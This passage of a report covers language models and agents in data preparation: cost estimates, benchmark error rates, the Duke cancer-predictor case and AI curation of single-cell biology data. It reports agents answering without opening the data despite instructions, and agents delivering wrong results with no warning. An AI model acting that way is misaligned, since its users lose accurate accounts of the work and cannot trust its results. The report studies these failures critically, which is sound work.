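Other agents clean data by operating older software. AutoDCWorkflow, for example, chooses a sequence of OpenRefine operations, such as removing stray spaces, then runs them and examines the result. Users can describe the table they want instead of learning OpenRefine's commands.

### The cost on a million rows

Suppose a health agency has one million patient records. The diagnosis field contains 5,000 distinct labels, and the agency wants to map each one to a standard term. Assume that a call to the model (one question and its answer) takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent. Real prices vary widely, but the ratios in the table would be similar.

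| Approach | Calls to the model | Time, one call after another | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every row | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | $1,000 |
| Ask about every distinct label | 5,000 | 83 minutes | $5 |
| Ask for one script | 1, plus a few for repairs | Minutes | Cents |

Asking the model about every row is wasteful, because each label occurs 200 times on average. The model might also give different answers for the same label, so that NIDDM became type 2 diabetes in most rows and type 1 in a few. Asking once per label guarantees that every row with the same label gets the same term. The agency could reduce the number of calls further, to 100, by putting 50 labels in each prompt.

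This saving depends on each label meaning the same thing at every hospital. If "none" means "healthy" at one hospital and "not recorded" at another, the agency has to ask about each combination of label and hospital. With four hospitals, that could take up to 20,000 calls, still a fiftieth of the original million.

A single script is cheapest, but on its own it works only for labels that follow a pattern. It could remove extra spaces and codes, and expand common abbreviations. The agency would probably do best to combine the methods. If a script resolved 4,600 of the labels, the model would need to answer questions about only the remaining 400.

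Checking the answers can easily cost more than producing them. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about 14 hours to check all 5,000, and their wages would come to far more than the $5 for the model. Checking a million separate answers at that speed would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

The agency can check the common labels more carefully than the rest. If the 500 most common labels cover 90 percent of the rows, a person can check those in 83 minutes and then check a random sample of 300 from the other 4,500. If all 300 are correct, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the less common labels are wrong. That could still leave up to 45 wrong labels, which may matter a great deal to someone studying a rare disease.

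An agent that hands most of the work to its tools falls between the script and the label-by-label questions in cost. It may need dozens of calls to inspect columns and review matches, but that number depends on the number of columns and labels, not rows. The agency can then apply the agent's file of matches to next year's records and ask the model only about new labels.

### Choosing a method

Asking the model directly is best for a modest number of items whose meaning matters, such as disease names or the doubtful pairs left after a filter. A program is better for dates, units and anything else that follows a rule, especially if the table is large or the researcher will receive a new version every month. An agent is best for an unfamiliar job with many different steps, if someone who understands the data is available to answer questions. If two tables already share a reliable patient number,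 a database can join them exactly, and a language model would only add a chance of error.

Published systems increasingly combine large models with cheaper tools. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* that systems for combining tables often use a large model only for the final choice. In Magneto, for example, a small language model lists likely matches for each column, and a large model ranks them. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar approach when budgets are tight, with rules or small models handling most of the data and a large model handling the rest.

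Small models usually need extra training before they can clean or combine data. In the 2022 tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) scored only 2.1 on finding errors in the Hospital data, even with ten examples. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 97.8. A large model can supply the training data. The error-detection system ZeroED groups similar values and has a large model label a few from each group as right or wrong. It then trains a small program on those labels to check the whole table.

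Agents are less well established. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had fully built and studied relatively few of them. But agents are probably more common in everyday use than in the literature, because published research tends to lag behind practice and many people now give data work to general-purpose coding agents, which no survey of data-preparation systems would count.

### Tasks that still need other tools

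A model that reads one row at a time can't detect problems that appear only in the table as a whole. If two patients have the same identification number, each row looks fine by itself, but a database query finds the duplicate. The same applies to totals that don't add up, and to a laboratory whose readings are all a little higher than other laboratories'. Zhou and colleagues suggest pairing language models with programs that calculate such facts about the whole table and pass them to the model.

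A model's answers about separate pairs of records can also contradict each other. It might match "Maria Novak" with "NOVAK, M." and "NOVAK, M." with "Milan Novak", but correctly reject a match between Maria and Milan. At least one of the two matches must be wrong, and the model can't detect this if it sees each pair separately. A program that groups all linked records will expose the contradiction, and a person or a model can then look at the three together.

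Speed is another reason to keep older methods. Chen and colleagues conclude that large models are still less efficient than conventional machine learning, even after recent work to make them more efficient. An organization that checks millions of transactions a day may need a small model trained for that task.

Both kinds of tool fail on uninformative column names. A column called X17 with values between 60 and 180 could hold glucose readings in mg/dL, heart rates or body weights in pounds. Comparing X17 with other columns may rule out some of these. If that doesn't settle it, the researcher has to ask, as with laboratory A's fasting patients.

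## How often do language models get data preparation wrong?

The error rate depends mostly on the task. The best models of 2026 match the columns of small public tables almost perfectly. When they have to find the right files, clean them and calculate an answer, they fail on about one task in five, roughly as often as professionals do. In the largest test so far on whole biology studies that start from raw data, the best model failed on more than half of the results.

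These rates come from benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with known answers. Most benchmarks count wrong answers without recording whether a user would have noticed them.

### Matching columns and records

In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set up three complete integration projects, on video games, companies and music. Each project combined three public tables. Graduate students on a data-integration course had already done the same projects by hand. The model produced the column matches, lookup tables and labelled examples, and ordinary software then processed the data.

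| Step | Students | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching columns | 67 of 67 correct | 67 of 67 correct |
| Labelling examples to train a record matcher | F1 of 91.6 | F1 of 93.7 |
| Supplying reference values to settle conflicts between sources | 81.6% accuracy | 77.3% accuracy |
| Setting up one project | At least 19 hours of work (estimate) | 1.9 hours of computing, about $9 |

When settling conflicts between sources, the model fell furthest behind the students on companies, where it supplied current revenue or headquarters even though the tables described an earlier year. The average gap of four points could be due to chance, because each project had only 15 to 23 test items for this step. The perfect score for columns may overstate the model's ability, because no table had more than ten columns and GPT-5.2 may have learned from the same public data.

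Larger collections of tables are harder. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) tested a matching system from Tessera Labs on 41 tasks. By default, the system guesses which target table a source table belongs to and searches only there. Its first choice was right for 75.7 percent of columns on average. Searching every table raised this to 83.1 percent, but made the matches for some columns worse. For example, a currency column was then matched to a column of the same name in the wrong table. The best method ran both searches and had a language model choose wherever they disagreed. It got 91.5 percent of columns right and about one in twelve wrong, at a cost of about one cent per column.

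A standard hard case is converting MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, to OMOP, a common format for health records. *ConStruM* (2026) got 61.9 percent of the columns right using GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The system Kirlik and colleagues tested got about 67 percent right.

Many of the remaining mistakes involve columns that look alike. *SINT-Flow* (2026) lists errors in which GPT-5.2 paired columns with similar names or values but different meanings. Results also vary by chance. In *LoStBench* (2026), which covers studies that question people repeatedly over many years, a small model ranked possible matches and a large one reordered them. In 90 of 450 cases, the large model's first reordering was worse than the small model's ranking.

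Language models do better at matching records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar registers. For most pairs, analysts had decided whether both records described the same person, company or ship. The rule-based program their organization had been using had an F1 score of 91.3, compared with 99.0 for GPT-4o and 98.2 for a model small enough to run on an organization's own computers.

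These scores are less impressive than they look. About 77 percent of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would score 87.0. A third of all pairs are matches that follow automatically from other matches. Still, the language models did improve on the rules. The rules tended to merge different people, such as two men on a Pakistani list who share a name but have different fathers and identity numbers. The language models had more trouble with names written in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic.

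### Repairing damaged values

In 2022, GPT-3 did very well at finding errors in the Hospital dataset, which describes real American hospitals. Nearly all the errors are letters or digits replaced with an x. If a hospital appeared in a model's training data, the model can restore its name from memory, but this would not help with a table of unfamiliar patients or compounds.

*Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the hospitals invented names and locations while keeping the errors in the same positions. One version used English words and another used meaningless syllables. The table gives F1 scores for repairing the columns that name or locate a hospital.

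| Model | Real names | Invented names, English words | Invented names, syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 94 | 71 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90 | 55 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 50 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 | 55 | 19 |

Some of this drop was unavoidable, because nobody can work out a missing digit in a random telephone number. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better with more. But the drop shows that a score on famous hospitals is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. The models did slightly better on newly published records of mostly the same hospitals, so memorization of the benchmark probably doesn't explain the drop.

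The models were much better at finding damage than at repairing it. On the syllable names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73 for finding errors and 16 for fixing them. A researcher could have the model mark suspect values and leave the repair to a method with better evidence. Baran, an older repair program, scored at least 91 on every version when it had the whole table and a list of the wrong cells. The table has several rows for each hospital, so an intact row can supply the missing letters. The language models saw only 20 rows at a time, each from a different hospital.

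A model's background knowledge can also lead it to change correct data. Yang and colleagues changed the directors of well-known films in a table and had models clean it. With the standard instructions, the commercial models changed 68 to 100 percent of these directors back to the real ones. When instructed to rely on the table, they changed back 0 to 40 percent, depending on the model. This is a serious problem for research, because a value that contradicts common knowledge may be a new finding.

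Not every model can reliably fix simple formatting errors. In a table of beers, 127 city entries had the state attached to the end of the city name. GPT-6.1-Sol fixed all 127, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed 20.

Some answer keys are wrong too. In Rayyan, a benchmark table of medical articles, spreadsheet software had changed dates and journal numbers in the supposedly correct version. Of the repairs credited to one cleaning system, 94 percent reproduced the changed date format, while a repair that matched the medical database PubMed received no credit.

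### From raw files to an answer

Tests of single steps don't measure how well a system decides which steps to take. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) contains 104 tasks built from about 1,700 real files in six fields, including archaeology, astronomy and wildfire prevention. Each task is a question in ordinary language, and the system has to find the relevant files, clean and combine them, and calculate the answer. The best system in the original tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 56 percent. Nine data practitioners scored 77 percent under the same conditions.

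Scores have risen quickly since then. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 81 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 79 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The best models are now level with the practitioners, but these results don't show that they are better, because a score of 82 percent on 104 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points and the comparison group had only nine people.

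GPT-5.5 scored only 22 percent on one of the study's five benchmarks. The best scores on the other four, which add noisy business tables, policy documents and web pages, were between 60 and 72 percent. Across all five, GPT-5.5 answered 54 percent of tasks without opening any data, although its instructions told it to calculate from the files. It was more than twice as accurate when it did open the data.

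Among models that do look at the data, the most common mistake is choosing the wrong part of it. For example, an agent might use a column of product prices without noticing a second column with the discounted prices. Arithmetic errors are rare.

Whole research projects are harder still. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data, research question and methods of 20 published studies in computational biology. The agents had to produce 138 results, such as tables of gene activity. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep the same biological meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 48 percent, and Kimi K3 reached 47 percent. The study had no human comparison group. GPT-6 Astra was not among the 13 models tested, and Opus 5.5 came out a month later, so the current best score is probably higher.

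The models did much worse on large datasets, averaging 10 percent on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data. They also had trouble processing the raw files. Results that came straight from those files passed 30 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for results one step further on.

### Errors that give no warning

A silent error produces a table that looks plausible but is wrong. For example, the glucose function stopped at "<2.0" but accepted "0.0" as a real measurement.

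*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 failed runs of a data-analysis agent on 1,054 tasks. In 405 of them (70 percent of the failures and 38 percent of all tasks), the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, so the best models should fail less often, but these results don't show whether they would report a larger share of their failures.

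In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so every row in one ranking was paired with every row in the other, giving 25 rows instead of five. In another task, it joined two tables but kept only the years present in both, which dropped a year of data.

Some programs pass the researcher's tests but later give wrong results. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) had 11 models write programs that update a table whenever new records arrive. Between 86 and 100 percent of the programs passed an ordinary test on fixed data. Kothari then delivered the same records late, twice or in a different order. Of the programs that had passed, between 7 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 79 percent (Codestral) now produced a wrong table without an error message. In a hospital study, such a program might count patients twice if a laboratory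 sent the same file again.

Warning one model about these problems cut its silent failures from 48 to 10.5 percent, but crashes rose from 9 to 37 percent. Its total failure rate fell only from 51 to 44 percent. The change was still useful, because a crash is much easier to deal with than a wrong table. Four engineers who tried five of the tasks also made mistakes, mostly with records that arrived out of order, but they made too few attempts to compare their error rate with the models'.

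### How small errors add up

Suppose a model fills in ten fields for each patient and gets each field right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fields are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. In a table of 1,000 patients, about 183 would have at least one error. To get 98 percent of records fully right, the model would need to get 99.8 percent of fields right.

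Errors are rarely independent in practice, so accuracy per field doesn't determine how many records are fully right. Suppose a model gets 98 percent of fields right in a dataset with ten fields per record. As many as 98 percent of records could be fully right if the errors all fell in the same few badly written records, but only 80 percent would be if no record had more than one error.

The pattern of errors often matters more than their number. If a model misreads 2 percent of diagnoses at random, the comparison between healthy and sick patients blurs slightly. If those errors all come from one hospital, the study may find a difference between hospitals that doesn't exist. A program that fails to convert one laboratory's glucose units makes the same mistake in every row from that laboratory. Such an error does more damage than scattered ones if it goes unnoticed, but it is also easier to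 spot than they are when someone plots the data by laboratory.

### The Duke cancer predictors

In 2006 a team at Duke University, including Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work against a patient's tumour. They trained it on gene activity in laboratory cancer cells, some sensitive to a drug and others resistant.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce the results. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009) describes what they found. Several published gene lists were shifted by one row, so they named the genes next to the ones used in the calculation. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped. One set of test data contained repeated samples, some of which had both labels.

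None of these errors stops a program from running. If the labels are reversed, the program still produces a predictor, but it selects the drug for the patients least likely to benefit. Duke had already begun clinical trials that used the predictors to choose treatments, and more than 100 patients enrolled. The university ended the trials in 2010, and journals retracted many of the team's papers.

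In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in research publications and other documents, which Potti neither admitted nor denied. The case therefore involved more than careless data preparation, and we can't use it to estimate how often honest mistakes do this much harm. But it shows that a shifted row and a swapped label can get through peer review and reach patients. Baggerly and Coombes argued that the most common errors are probably simple ones, which poor documentation hides.

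### Is data preparation mundane?

Converting units or removing extra spaces takes time but little judgement. Many other data preparation decisions require more judgement, although people often call the work mundane. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) describes a brain-imaging table whose diagnosis column contains 0 and 1, with no record of which means schizophrenia. A wrong guess would swap the patients with the healthy volunteers.

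Even experts who understand the data prepare them differently. In *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) had seven researchers independently repeat each of two published studies. No two researchers ended up with the same sample size. Their estimates varied three to four times as much as their reported uncertainty would suggest. In one of the studies, they disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

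*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), a later experiment with 146 teams, separated cleaning from other choices. The teams estimated how a US programme that gave work permits to some immigrants who had arrived as children affected full-time employment. Each team did the task three times, under tighter rules each time. The last two columns show the range covering the middle half of the teams.

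| Round | What the organizers fixed | Range of estimated effects | Range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| 2 | The research design | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| 3 | The design and the cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points | Effectively 0 |

Supplying cleaned data cut the range of estimates by 40 percent between the second and third rounds. The first round may be a fairer baseline, since the second round's range was wide partly because many teams didn't follow the prescribed design. Compared with the first round, the range fell by 23 percent. Either way, cleaning decisions affected the results, but most of the disagreement remained when every team had the same cleaned data.

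A model can make no outright mistakes and still produce a different table from the one another competent person would have produced. Scoring the model against a single correct answer does not account for this.

An agent can address this worry by recording every choice it makes and then running the alternatives. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of a dataset, far more than a person would prepare by hand, and a script could often run them all overnight. The researcher could then report how much the result depends on the choices. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and it would improve on most current papers, which present one version.

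Running the alternatives works only for choices that the agent recognizes. The agent that matched "Country" to country of birth in the cancer data didn't treat that as a choice, so it would not have run the alternative. Someone also has to rule out the unreasonable versions before seeing the results, because otherwise a researcher with 1,024 answers can pick the one they prefer.

### Checks that catch errors

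The most reliable checks don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. One such check compares the data with a fixed schema, which lists the permitted columns, types, ranges and links between tables. In *Schemas That Hold* (2026), a model proposes how to load scientific tables into a database, code tests the proposal, and a person approves it. Over 25 runs on biomedical data, the code caught every faulty first proposal, and the system repaired all but one, which a reviewer fixed. The system also matched 45.4 million values in the database to the source files, and none of nine planted errors got through without being flagged. Each run cost less than a dollar.

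A schema can't catch a wrong value that looks valid, such as the country of a patient's hospital in a column for country of birth. Yan and colleagues found a similar limit in their system, which compares each step with what the data contain. It rejects a search for "United States" if the country column holds only "USA" and "Canada". The system cut silent errors from 405 to 289. Among delivered results, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent, but errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent.

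Asking another model to check the answer is not very reliable. When Sourati and colleagues added a verifying agent to the strongest models, it approved 87 percent of their wrong answers. Comparing the results of two different methods is more useful. Kirlik and colleagues ran two searches that gave different results for 26 percent of columns, and a person with limited time could check those columns first.

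People should also check a random sample, because two methods can make the same mistake. If 2 percent of records are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one wrong record. If 0.2 percent are wrong, the chance is only 18 percent. A small audit can therefore catch a bad table, but finding no errors doesn't show that the table is nearly perfect. Kothari points out that the easiest extra test for programs that will run repeatedly is to run them a second time on the same data.

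A record of where each value came from, including the file, the row and every change, makes errors much quicker to trace, though it doesn't prevent them. Baggerly and Coombes had to use the published files to work out what the Duke team had done, because the papers didn't fully describe the steps. With a complete record, a reader could have compared the gene names before and after each step and found where the rows shifted.

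The most convincing check is to reproduce a known result. Before merging the two laboratories' tables, the researcher could calculate laboratory A's average glucose and compare it with the figure in that laboratory's report. This tests all the steps together, including ones nobody thought to check separately. If the figures differ, the error could be on either side, since published results contain errors too. A match is evidence only about the data behind that result. For data that nobody has analysed before, the researcher may have to start with an older subset that has a trusted result, then run the same program on the rest.

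## What has automated data preparation changed in biology?

Automated data preparation has made biology's shared datasets much larger. AI agents find and label the data in the largest public collection of single-cell data, which grew from 230 million cells in February 2025 to more than 502 million in January 2026. These labels contain more errors than labels written by experts. There is also little direct evidence that the extra data have produced better models of how cells behave.

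### Why biology suits automation

Biologists share an unusual amount of raw data. Many journals and funders require them to deposit it in public archives such as the Sequence Read Archive (SRA) and the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), both run by the NCBI, a US government centre. Anyone can download most of these files without asking, although some human genetic data still need approval. Getting permission therefore causes less delay than in the companies and hospitals that Constantin and Blekhman describe, and preparing the data accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

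GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew more than 30-fold in a decade, according to *Enhanced semantic classification of microbiome sample origins using large language models (LLMs)*. The same paper attributes inconsistent sample descriptions to the Sequence Read Archive's loose requirements. The archive has many optional fields for describing a sample but requires only a few, and submitters have a lot of freedom in how they fill them in. One laboratory may write a mouse strain as C57BL/6 and another as C57/Bl6, while a third mentions it only in the published paper.

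Laboratories also process their raw data differently, which matters a great deal in single-cell sequencing. This technique measures which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. An active gene is one that the cell is copying into RNA, so the method counts RNA copies:

1. The laboratory separates the cells and attaches a short DNA tag to the RNA from each one.
2. A sequencing machine reads millions of short fragments together with their tags.
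3. A program works out which gene each fragment came from and counts the fragments for each gene in each cell.

The result is a count matrix, a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. The third step involves choices that could lead two laboratories to publish noticeably different tables from identical fragments. For example, a fresh RNA copy contains stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out before using the copy. Some laboratories count fragments from introns and others ignore them. This choice matters most when a laboratory has sequenced RNA only from the cell's nucleus, where much of it is still uncut.

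### Batch effects

A *batch effect* is a difference between datasets that the laboratory caused, not the biology. One team may leave tissue on the bench for longer, use a different chemical kit or sequence each cell more thoroughly. Suppose two laboratories measure the same gene in healthy and diseased cells:

| | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Laboratory 2 | 20 | 24 |

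The disease raises the count by 4 in both laboratories, and laboratory 2's methods add 10 to every count. An analyst who has all four counts can subtract the 10. But if laboratory 1 had sequenced only healthy cells and laboratory 2 only diseased ones, the analyst would see a difference of 14, and no program could determine from those two counts that the laboratories caused most of it.

Running the same counting program on everyone's raw data removes differences caused by software, but not those that arose during laboratory work. Statistical methods can reduce these batch effects, but they require records of which laboratory, donor and kit each cell came from. If those records are wrong, a correction can leave the batch effect in place or erase a real biological difference.

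### Curation by hand

The best-known hand-curated collection, described in *CZ CELLxGENE Discover*, contains data on over 93 million cells from many research groups. Contributors supply their counts in a common format and describe each cell with ontology terms for features such as tissue, disease and cell type. A program checks the format, and curators work with the contributors to fix problems before the data go online.

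Preparing biological data takes a lot of skilled time. *latch-curate* (Workman, 2025) describes the work at LatchBio, a company that prepares such data for drug developers. Its curators need to understand biology at PhD level, analyse single-cell data and write code for files that different authors arrange differently. The slowest task is building the count matrix from those files. LatchBio's staff curated about ten million cells from roughly 200 datasets by hand before they automated parts of the process.

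Those figures imply about 50,000 cells per dataset, so CELLxGENE's 93 million cells would amount to nearly 1,900 datasets. If a curator spent two working days on each, the collection would take one person about 16 years, and 502 million cells would take about 87 years. Two days is an assumption, but even at one day per dataset, curating the larger collection would be a major expense.

Some projects reduce the cost by training less specialized staff. Gemma, a University of British Columbia database of gene-activity experiments, employs undergraduate research assistants who follow written guidelines. A second curator sometimes reviews their work.

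### How scBaseCount works

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, took a different approach. In February 2025 it released scBaseCount, which Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025) describes as the first single-cell dataset that AI agents curated and reprocessed at scale from public data. The work has three parts:

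1. **Finding records.** A set of agents called SRAgent searches the SRA. Arc Institute's *SRAgent* lists the tools, which include the NCBI's own search service, a database copy of the archive's records and the NCBI's web pages. The agents can also inspect the sequence data, which helps when a description is vague or wrong.
2. **Labelling them.** The agents read each record and fill in a fixed set of fields, including species, tissue, disease, cell line, any drug or genetic change, and the kit that the laboratory used. They also record whether the sample consists of whole cells or only nuclei.
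3. **Recounting the fragments.** A conventional program, STARsolo, processes the raw data from every study in the same way. It produces several counts for each cell, some with introns and some without, so users can pick the one that suits their question.

The preprint that introduced the collection, under its earlier name *scBaseCamp*, tested the benefit of recounting on studies that mixed whole cells and nuclei. Uniform processing reduced the artificial differences between datasets. Collections that reuse each laboratory's published counts can't recount the data this way, because the published tables don't contain the fragments that were counted.

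Arc Institute's *scBaseCount* collection covered 27 species and 75 tissues by January 2026. *scCompass* describes a collection of nearly 105 million cells from 13 species, with standardized processing.

The Arc Institute made the task easier by concentrating on data from 10x Genomics equipment, which produces files with a predictable structure. It also processed some datasets by hand because their owners had published them through CELLxGENE but never uploaded them to the sequence archives. The size of scBaseCount is therefore evidence of what agents can do with fairly regular raw files. A collection covering every kind of biological measurement would be harder to build.

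### How accurate the labels are

A known flaw in scBaseCount is that SRAgent takes each sample's disease label from the summary of the whole study rather than from the description of that sample. In a COVID-19 study, every sample may therefore be labeled "COVID-19", including those from healthy volunteers.

Suppose half the people in such a study are healthy, and a gene averages 10 in them and 14 in the patients. An analyst who trusts the labels will calculate an average of 12 for "COVID-19". When they compare that with healthy people from elsewhere, the effect of the disease will appear to be half its real size. More cells would make the analyst more confident in this result without correcting it.

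*AI-ready data starts with data quality* (Keel, Karim and Ruff) compares three sets of labels for the same single-cell datasets. Language-model agents used each set in turn to answer the same questions, such as which samples fit a given description.

| Labels | Share of the right samples found | Share of returned samples that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GEO descriptions | 58% | 82% | 60 |
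| scBaseCount | 80% | 73% | 70 |
| Expert curation | 94% | 95% | 92 |

The agents found many more of the right samples with scBaseCount than with the original descriptions, but a larger share of what they returned was wrong, as one would expect if healthy samples carry disease labels. scBaseCount is clearly the better starting point for a researcher who will check every sample, but the original descriptions might do less harm if the results go straight into a statistical test.

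Keel and colleagues work for Rancho BioSciences, which sells expert curation, so the company benefits from a result that favours experts. Their test also measured how well agents could search the labels, which only indirectly shows how many labels are correct.

A larger academic study, *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4o's labelling on more than 9,000 experiments that Gemma's curators had already labelled. GPT-4o read each experiment's GEO record and, where possible, parts of the published paper. It then had to name the mouse strain or cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing for years) and choose the matching ontology term.

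GPT-4o identified every strain correctly in 77 percent of the mouse experiments and every cell line correctly in 59 percent of the other experiments. Cell lines were harder partly because the ontology lists about 46,000 of them, compared with 156 mouse strains. Many cell lines also have short codes that look alike. In one case, the model reported "NoCa" as a cell line, but it was the study's abbreviation for patients with no cancer.

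When the curators reviewed their disagreements with the model, they found that their own labels were wrong in 230 of about 6,000 mouse experiments, or 3.8 percent. The true number may be higher, because they didn't review cases where the model agreed with them. Many of the errors came from inconsistent records, such as those with one strain in the summary and a slightly different one in the sample list.

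GPT-4o is an old model, but on samples of 500 experiments, Rogic and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and the newer Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the records. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which told the model not to name a specific substrain without evidence, did significantly reduce a common type of error.

The most useful feature for a curator may be the quotations the model had to copy from the source to support each answer. In one experiment it named the strain FVB/NJ, but its quotation contained only "FVB", so a curator could see the mistake without rereading the record. Over 98 percent of the quotations matched the source in an automated comparison that ignored differences in punctuation and spacing. The labels are often wrong, but the quotations make them much easier to check.

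Models can also learn from a list of approved terms how to standardize labels. *Metadata Harmonization from Biological Datasets with Language Models* (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on artificial misspellings and variants of such terms. The best result was 96 percent accuracy for terms in the training dictionary and 17 percent for terms outside it. If half of a laboratory's labels fell outside the dictionary, overall accuracy would be about 57 percent.

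By the preprint's estimate, the method could cut the work of standardizing known terms by up to 96 percent, but someone would still have to find the 4 percent that were wrong.

### Preparing whole studies

Even when files are labelled correctly, it can be unclear which file belongs to which result. *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI* describes an attempt to repeat the analyses in two papers on *Candidozyma auris*, a fungus that infects people. Counting the sequenced fragments was straightforward, but it was hard to work out which deposited dataset corresponded to which sample in a figure. Published work may also use an older version of an organism's genome, with different gene names and positions.

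LatchBio's latch-curate handles this kind of work in six steps. Conventional software downloads the files and transforms the counts, while agents build the count matrix, remove poor-quality cells, identify cell types and standardize the metadata. Each agent writes code and repeats the work until it passes a set of tests, such as whether every gene has a unique identifier. A curator then looks at plots and either approves the result or asks for changes.

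An agent may work for 5 to 30 minutes before it needs review, so one curator can supervise several datasets at once. Workman reports large gains in speed and accuracy but gives no measurements of either, and writes that full automation was not yet achievable in mid-2025.

A more recent system does more of the work without supervision. Prima Mente's *Automating training and ground truth data for BioAI models and evals* (2026) describes Prima Daedalus, which the company uses to turn published experiments into data for its own biological models. It has three stages:

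1. **Reading the study and getting the data.** One agent reads the paper and lists the findings that the system should be able to reproduce. Another locates the files and checks the licence, the sample metadata and any processed data from the original authors.
2. **Processing the data.** An agent looks for a suitable program, first among the company's own and then among those that other biologists have published. If neither works, another agent writes the missing steps or adapts the original authors' code.
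3. **Evaluating the result.** The system compares its output with the paper's findings before it releases the dataset for training or testing models.

People can add approval points throughout. One comes before the system downloads the raw data, which can be expensive to store and process. The company intends scientists to choose the questions, approve the spending and judge the evidence.

Prima Mente tried the system on three published studies, each using a type of measurement new to the company. The first, on dementia, measured the different versions of RNA that each gene produces in single cells. The second measured RNA circulating in the blood of people with cancer. The third measured how accessible each part of the genome is to the proteins that read it. The system recovered the main findings of all three studies, and in some cases it found previously unreported events or performed better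 than the original analysis.

Prima Mente reports that the work took days instead of months and cost a fraction of what manual preparation would have, but it was measuring its own product. Three successes are too few to estimate reliably how often the system would fail on other papers. On a harder test of long single-cell analyses, LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* found that the best agents passed only 25 percent of their runs.

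Agents can also find mistakes in earlier preparation. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out biological research and reviews its own analyses. During one review, the system compared donors' identities across tables and found 13 wrong ages and 6 wrong sexes in an analysis of DNA fragments from blood. These errors had flipped the results for 4,170 regions of the genome, and the system withdrew the conclusions that depended on them. It also rejected an older set of tables in which counts were listed under the wrong gene names, much as in the Duke cancer studies. A person could have made the same comparisons, but few would recheck every donor after the analysis had produced plausible results.

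### Have more data produced better models?

Many teams want harmonized single-cell data to train "virtual cells", models that predict how switching off a gene or adding a drug will change a cell's gene activity. If the shortage of prepared data were the main obstacle, these models should have improved a great deal as the collections grew.

The early results were disappointing. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven did better than the simple methods. Five of them were foundation models, which learn from large general collections of data before anyone adapts them to a task. One of the simple methods predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding up their separate effects. If the first change raised the activity of a third gene by 3 units and the second raised it by 2,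 the method predicted a rise of 5 units.

The three researchers also tested which kinds of data improved a simple model's predictions. Data from large collections of ordinary cells helped only slightly, while data from experiments in which scientists had changed genes helped more. This makes sense because data from undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene controls which.

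Critics replied that the scoring was partly to blame. Most genes barely respond to any particular change, so a method that always predicts the average response can score well without using any information about the gene in question. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that deep-learning models beat this method on measures that give responsive genes more weight.

DenAdel and colleagues varied the amount of training data directly, training hundreds of models on samples from a collection of about 22 million cells. Performance on tasks such as identifying cell types levelled off at a fraction of the full collection. Adding more cells like those already in the collection evidently does little to improve models of that design.

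Results from 2026 are more encouraging. In March, the company Xaira Therapeutics presented X-Cell, a model with up to 4.9 billion parameters. GEN's *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology* describes it as the first virtual-cell model to demonstrate a scaling law, a regular improvement in performance as a model or its training grows. X-Cell learned from experiments that disturbed cells, so its results don't show that archived data on undisturbed cells would bring the same improvement.

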